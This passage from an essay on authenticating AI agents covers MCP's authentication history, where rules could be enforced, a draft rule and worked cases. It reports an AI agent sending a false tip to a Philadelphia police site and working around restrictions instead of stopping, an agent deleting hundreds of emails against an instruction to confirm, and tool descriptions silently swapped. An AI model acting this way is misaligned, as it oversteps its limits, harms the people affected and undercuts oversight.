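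These rules mostly make somebody responsible for access to sensitive data or money, and let them decide how to treat AI agents. None of the rules requires an agent to have its own identity.

### Five versions of MCP in twenty months

MCP's history shows what a written standard can achieve without an enforcer. Dhamsania sets out what each version changed. The last column of the table below gives one protection that a server or client would lack if its developer stopped updating at that version.

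| Version | Change to authentication | Missing if the developer stopped there |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None; each developer decided | Any standard login |
| March 2025 | A login framework based on OAuth | A requirement to tie tokens to one server |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server that a token is for | Client IDs backed by a web domain |
| November 2025 | Metadata documents added as a recommended way to identify clients | The issuer check against mix-ups |
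| July 2026 | Dynamic registration deprecated; clients must check the issuer | Nothing yet |

Dhamsania infers that servers from the first year probably still rely on assumptions that MCP has abandoned, but gives no measurements. The scans provide some support, since at least two fifths of remote servers were still open in 2026, over a year after MCP gained a login framework. But neither Zhou and colleagues nor Aleinikov tracked the same servers from one version to the next, so we don't know how many older servers have been updated.

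Authorization is still optional in MCP, so a server without it doesn't violate the protocol. The rules that become mandatory once a developer chooses OAuth are a better test of compliance. The missing resource parameters that WorkOS reports break those rules. The flaws that Zhou and colleagues found in OAuth servers are less clear evidence, because some weakened security without breaking MCP's rules.

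Backward compatibility is probably part of the reason. An old server can keep working with new clients if both use an old version of the protocol, so its owner has little incentive to update. A client could change that by refusing to use any version older than June 2025's, but this would break its users' existing tools.

Because standards change so quickly, a law would do better to state what a credential must prove and leave the method to the standards. If a law had required dynamic client registration in November 2025, when MCP still offered it alongside the new documents, it would have been requiring a deprecated method eight months later. *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, similarly warns that static or rarely updated frameworks will struggle to keep pace with agents.

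### Where somebody could enforce a requirement

| Place | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | The program at the other end of the connection | It refuses to continue |
| Tool registry or app directory | The directory's operator, before listing a tool and at intervals | The tool loses its listing |
| Cloud platform | A gateway, on every call | The call never reaches the server |
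| Payment network | Card companies and banks, under contract | A refused payment, extra charges or loss of card acceptance |
| Buyer | The customer, before purchase and in audits | A lost sale or a breach of contract |
| Insurer | An underwriter before the policy starts, and an investigator after a claim | A higher premium, or no payout |
| Law | A regulator or court, often after harm | A fine, an order or damages |

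A protocol can enforce authentication on clients more easily than on servers. A server that requires a token forces every client to log in, but a client works fine with an open server, so its developer has no reason to reject one. If MCP made authorization compulsory, the open servers would stay open unless the most popular clients refused to use them for anything beyond reading public data.

A directory can test servers before it lists them. AllMCPs already contacts the servers in its directory without a credential, so it could require any that return a list of sensitive tools to add a login. Testing whether a server would carry out a stranger's request is harder, because the test might delete something. Removing a server from the directory also doesn't remove copies that people have already installed, as with the Postmark impostor.

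Cloud platforms are in the best position to require authentication, because they can stop a bad call before it does any harm. Dhamsania describes Microsoft guidance that recommends putting a gateway in front of a company's servers. The gateway rejects any call without a valid token for the intended server, and a registry alongside it pins the tool definitions. All the servers then follow the same rule, whatever their developers' habits. A cloud company could go further and make such a gateway the default, so that a customer would have to switch it off to expose an open server. THE Journal's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Alliance for AI Agent Security* (2026) reports that NVIDIA and 36 partners are combining open tools for workload identity and agent controls across several clouds, which should make this easier for customers that use more than one. A default gateway would not cover a server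 that someone runs at home.

Payment networks have unusual power because a merchant that can no longer accept cards may go out of business. The card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, already requires companies to limit the access of application and system accounts, and it binds merchants through their contracts with banks. The networks could require proof of an agent's mandate in the same way. But this would cover only purchases, not other actions such as deleting a customer database.

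Buyers can write a requirement into a contract without waiting for anyone else to act. Ana's company could refuse to buy an expenses system unless it records agents and users separately. A government or a large bank often has enough power over its suppliers to insist on such a term, but a small hotel does not.

Insurers have already enforced authentication for people. In 2022 Travelers, a US insurer, asked a court to cancel an Illinois electronics company's policy after a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had wrongly stated that it protected administrators' access with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer could also ask whether a company authenticates its agents, and a company that answered falsely would risk losing its cover after an attack.

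### A draft rule

A workable rule could combine these places, with the law or a contract stating the duty and a gateway carrying out most of the checks. It might read as follows:

| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Calls covered | A tool server that accepts calls over a network must authenticate the caller before it returns non-public data, changes a record, sends a message, spends money or runs a command. |
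| Strength of proof | The credential must work only at that server and expire within an hour. It must identify the agent, its operator and any user it acts for. For payments, health records and administrator commands, it must also be tied to a key. |
| Exemptions | Local servers that only the host can reach, and servers that offer only public data to read. The exemption ends when a server gains a tool that does more. |
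| Logs | The agent's operator and the server each record the agent, the user or a pseudonym, the tool, a hash of its definition, the time and the outcome. They keep these records for 12 months and include refused calls. |
| Changes to a tool | The agent's operator must withhold a tool whose definition has changed until somebody approves it. The operator of a remote server must tell customers before it changes how the server uses their data. |

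The first part depends on what a call does, so a developer can't avoid it by switching from MCP to another protocol. The second part doesn't name OAuth or any other method, but many current logins would fail it because they identify only the product, not the company running it. The twelve-month period matches how long PCI DSS already requires merchants to keep their logs.

The fifth part is the weakest because a dishonest operator won't announce that it has started copying passport numbers, and checking a tool's definition won't reveal a change in its code. The duty would still give customers a clearer claim against an operator who hid such a change, and it would prevent operators from silently replacing tool descriptions, which Invariant Labs showed was possible.

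### The weather tool and the expense claim

Suppose a hobbyist writes a weather tool and runs it on a laptop through the private channel between host and server. The rule places no requirements on the hobbyist as the server's owner. That remains true if the hobbyist puts the tool on the internet, because a stranger who calls it learns only the forecast. The hobbyist might still want a login, for example if the tool uses a forecasting service that charges for each request.

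Under the exemption's last sentence, if somebody extended the server to handle information about people, as in the NSA's example, it would need a login before the new tool went live. A directory or gateway could detect a new tool in the server's list, but if the owner added people's locations to an existing tool, probably only the owner would know.

The rule fully covers Ana's expenses agent, but following it would be easy. Her company runs the login service and can issue a token that names her and the agent, works only at the expenses server and lasts ten minutes. That token would be enough to submit a claim. Changing the account that receives her repayments would count as a payment, so the server should also require a key-bound token. If the server supplied a different tool definition, the agent would have to hold the claim until an administrator had reviewed the new definition.

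The main difficulty would be older software. If the expenses system accepts only one permanent key, the company can put a gateway in front of it that checks the assistant's token and holds the old key without sharing it. The gateway's log would then identify both Ana and the assistant, but the expenses system's own log still wouldn't.

### A stranger's agent on a public website

Suppose a stranger's agent opens a small hotel's website. It can read the room prices without identifying itself, just as a person can. If it books a room through an account, the hotel can require the usual login, but can't tell the agent from the user if the user has shared their password with it. If the hotel lets guests book without an account, it has no login at which to check who is booking.

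The duty to authenticate agents has to fall on whoever runs them, because a website can't enforce a rule against agents it can't recognise. A company that hosts agents could sign all their web requests with a method such as Web Bot Auth, and a regulator could test whether it did. But someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer can leave out the signature, and the agent's requests will look to the website like an ordinary visitor's.

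The hotel can use signatures to give known agents better treatment, such as faster access or permission to make several bookings. It can't conclude that an unsigned visitor is human, so the rule would benefit agents that cooperate but do little to block others.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

A case from July 2026 shows how much a signature might have done. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Fortune reported in October. The tip was labelled as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

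Suppose the draft rule had required Anthropic to sign every request its agents sent to outside websites. The police site could have recognised the sender as an Anthropic agent and rejected the tip or put it in a separate queue. An officer who saw the tip could have contacted Anthropic that day, without waiting for the company to find it. Investigators could also have searched for other requests with the same signature.

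This assumes that the police site checked signatures, which a public form has had little reason to do. If it didn't, the request would have received the same spam label, and the signature would have helped only later, when somebody looked. A signature also wouldn't have made the tip true or stopped Claude from sending it. Anthropic controlled the agent and could have blocked it from submitting forms. It has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which addresses the cause much more directly than a signature would.

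Reporting is a separate duty from identification. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, including three on working with affected parties, notifying the government and telling the public. A deadline for notifying affected parties would have addressed part of the Philadelphia complaint, but Anthropic had to detect the tip before it could report it. A log of every form an agent submits, reviewed by a person, would probably have saved more time here than a stronger credential.

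Requiring proof from everyone who uses the form would have been a mistake, because people who know something about a murder may be afraid of the murderer. Police tip lines commonly let them stay anonymous for that reason.

### Cost and gatekeeping

Compulsory authentication would burden small developers more, relative to their size, than large ones. A developer working alone has to understand OAuth, store keys safely and keep up with each revision of MCP. In a comment to NIST, the identity company SpruceID (2026) criticizes the "per-interaction friction" of traditional OAuth delegation and proposes that the environment in which an agent runs should supply the agent's identity, as it already supplies storage and network access. A reader of NIST's August post, from the software project Atsign, made the related point that guidance won't fix habits developers adopted for speed, and that the safe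 way has to be the easiest one.

These are good arguments about who should do the work. If the platform issues the credential and the gateway checks it, the developer has little code to write, and the exemptions cover most hobby projects. A small company that handles private data would still face a real cost, but it's hard to see why its customers should bear the risk instead, since a leaked medical record does the same harm whatever the company's size.

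If most developers rely on a few cloud platforms for agent identity, that conveniently solves the cost problem but makes the second objection worse, because those platforms can decide whose agents work. An airline that must choose which web domains to trust will probably start with the largest AI companies and may never add the others, so a new company could have a sound product that no airline accepts.

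astral100 (2026), a comment to NIST whose primary author is an AI agent, argues for identities that an agent can take from one host to another without a central registry. It points to more than 40 autonomous agents on the network behind Bluesky that use decentralised identifiers. Some developers there have drafted a disclosure scheme in which the agent publishes a statement naming its operator, the operator publishes a matching one, and others trust the claim only if the two agree. Either side can end the arrangement by deleting its statement.

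A rule could reduce gatekeeping by allowing any credential that meets the required standard, whoever issued it, and by making large platforms publish their reasons for refusing an agent. The airline still wouldn't have to trust everyone. Matching statements show that an operator accepts responsibility for an agent, but an operator with a bad record can start again under a new identifier. Services will therefore keep favouring operators they know, and a rule can only ensure that new operators have a way to establish themselves.

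### Anonymity and box-ticking

A rule that requires a name on every call could end anonymous use of agents, such as to look up an embarrassing illness or contact a journalist. The draft rule exempts access to public information and allows pseudonyms in the logs, so a clinic wouldn't learn who was reading its website.

But the agent's operator could usually connect the pseudonym to a customer, and a court could order it to do so. That risk may be too great for a witness who wants an agent to help submit a tip. The rule could let the operator delete the link at once for tip lines and similar services, but abusers would use the same exception, and the police would again receive tips that they couldn't trace. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether it is worse to put witnesses at risk or to let abusers go untraced.

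Companies may also comply only on paper. A company could truthfully tell an auditor that it uses OAuth while still giving every agent access to everything. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without evidence that the agent behaves safely. It proposes requiring a behavioural safety certificate for access in sensitive settings and involving insurers in the assessment. This addresses a real gap, but the certificate could easily become another formality, because an agent's behaviour can change with its model, prompt or memory after the test.

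A better audit would try to break the rule. The auditor could call the expenses server with no token, with an expired one, and with a valid one meant for the calendar. The auditor could then use Ana's token to request her manager's claim, and change a word in a tool's description to see whether the assistant still used the tool. Each test is pass or fail, and a company that had only installed a login would probably fail the last two. astral100 makes the same distinction between limits that a system enforces and instructions that an agent is supposed to follow. Its example is an AI agent that deleted hundreds of emails in February 2026, although its user, a director of AI alignment at Meta, had told it to confirm before acting. The agent had full access to the mailbox, and the instruction was no longer in its memory.
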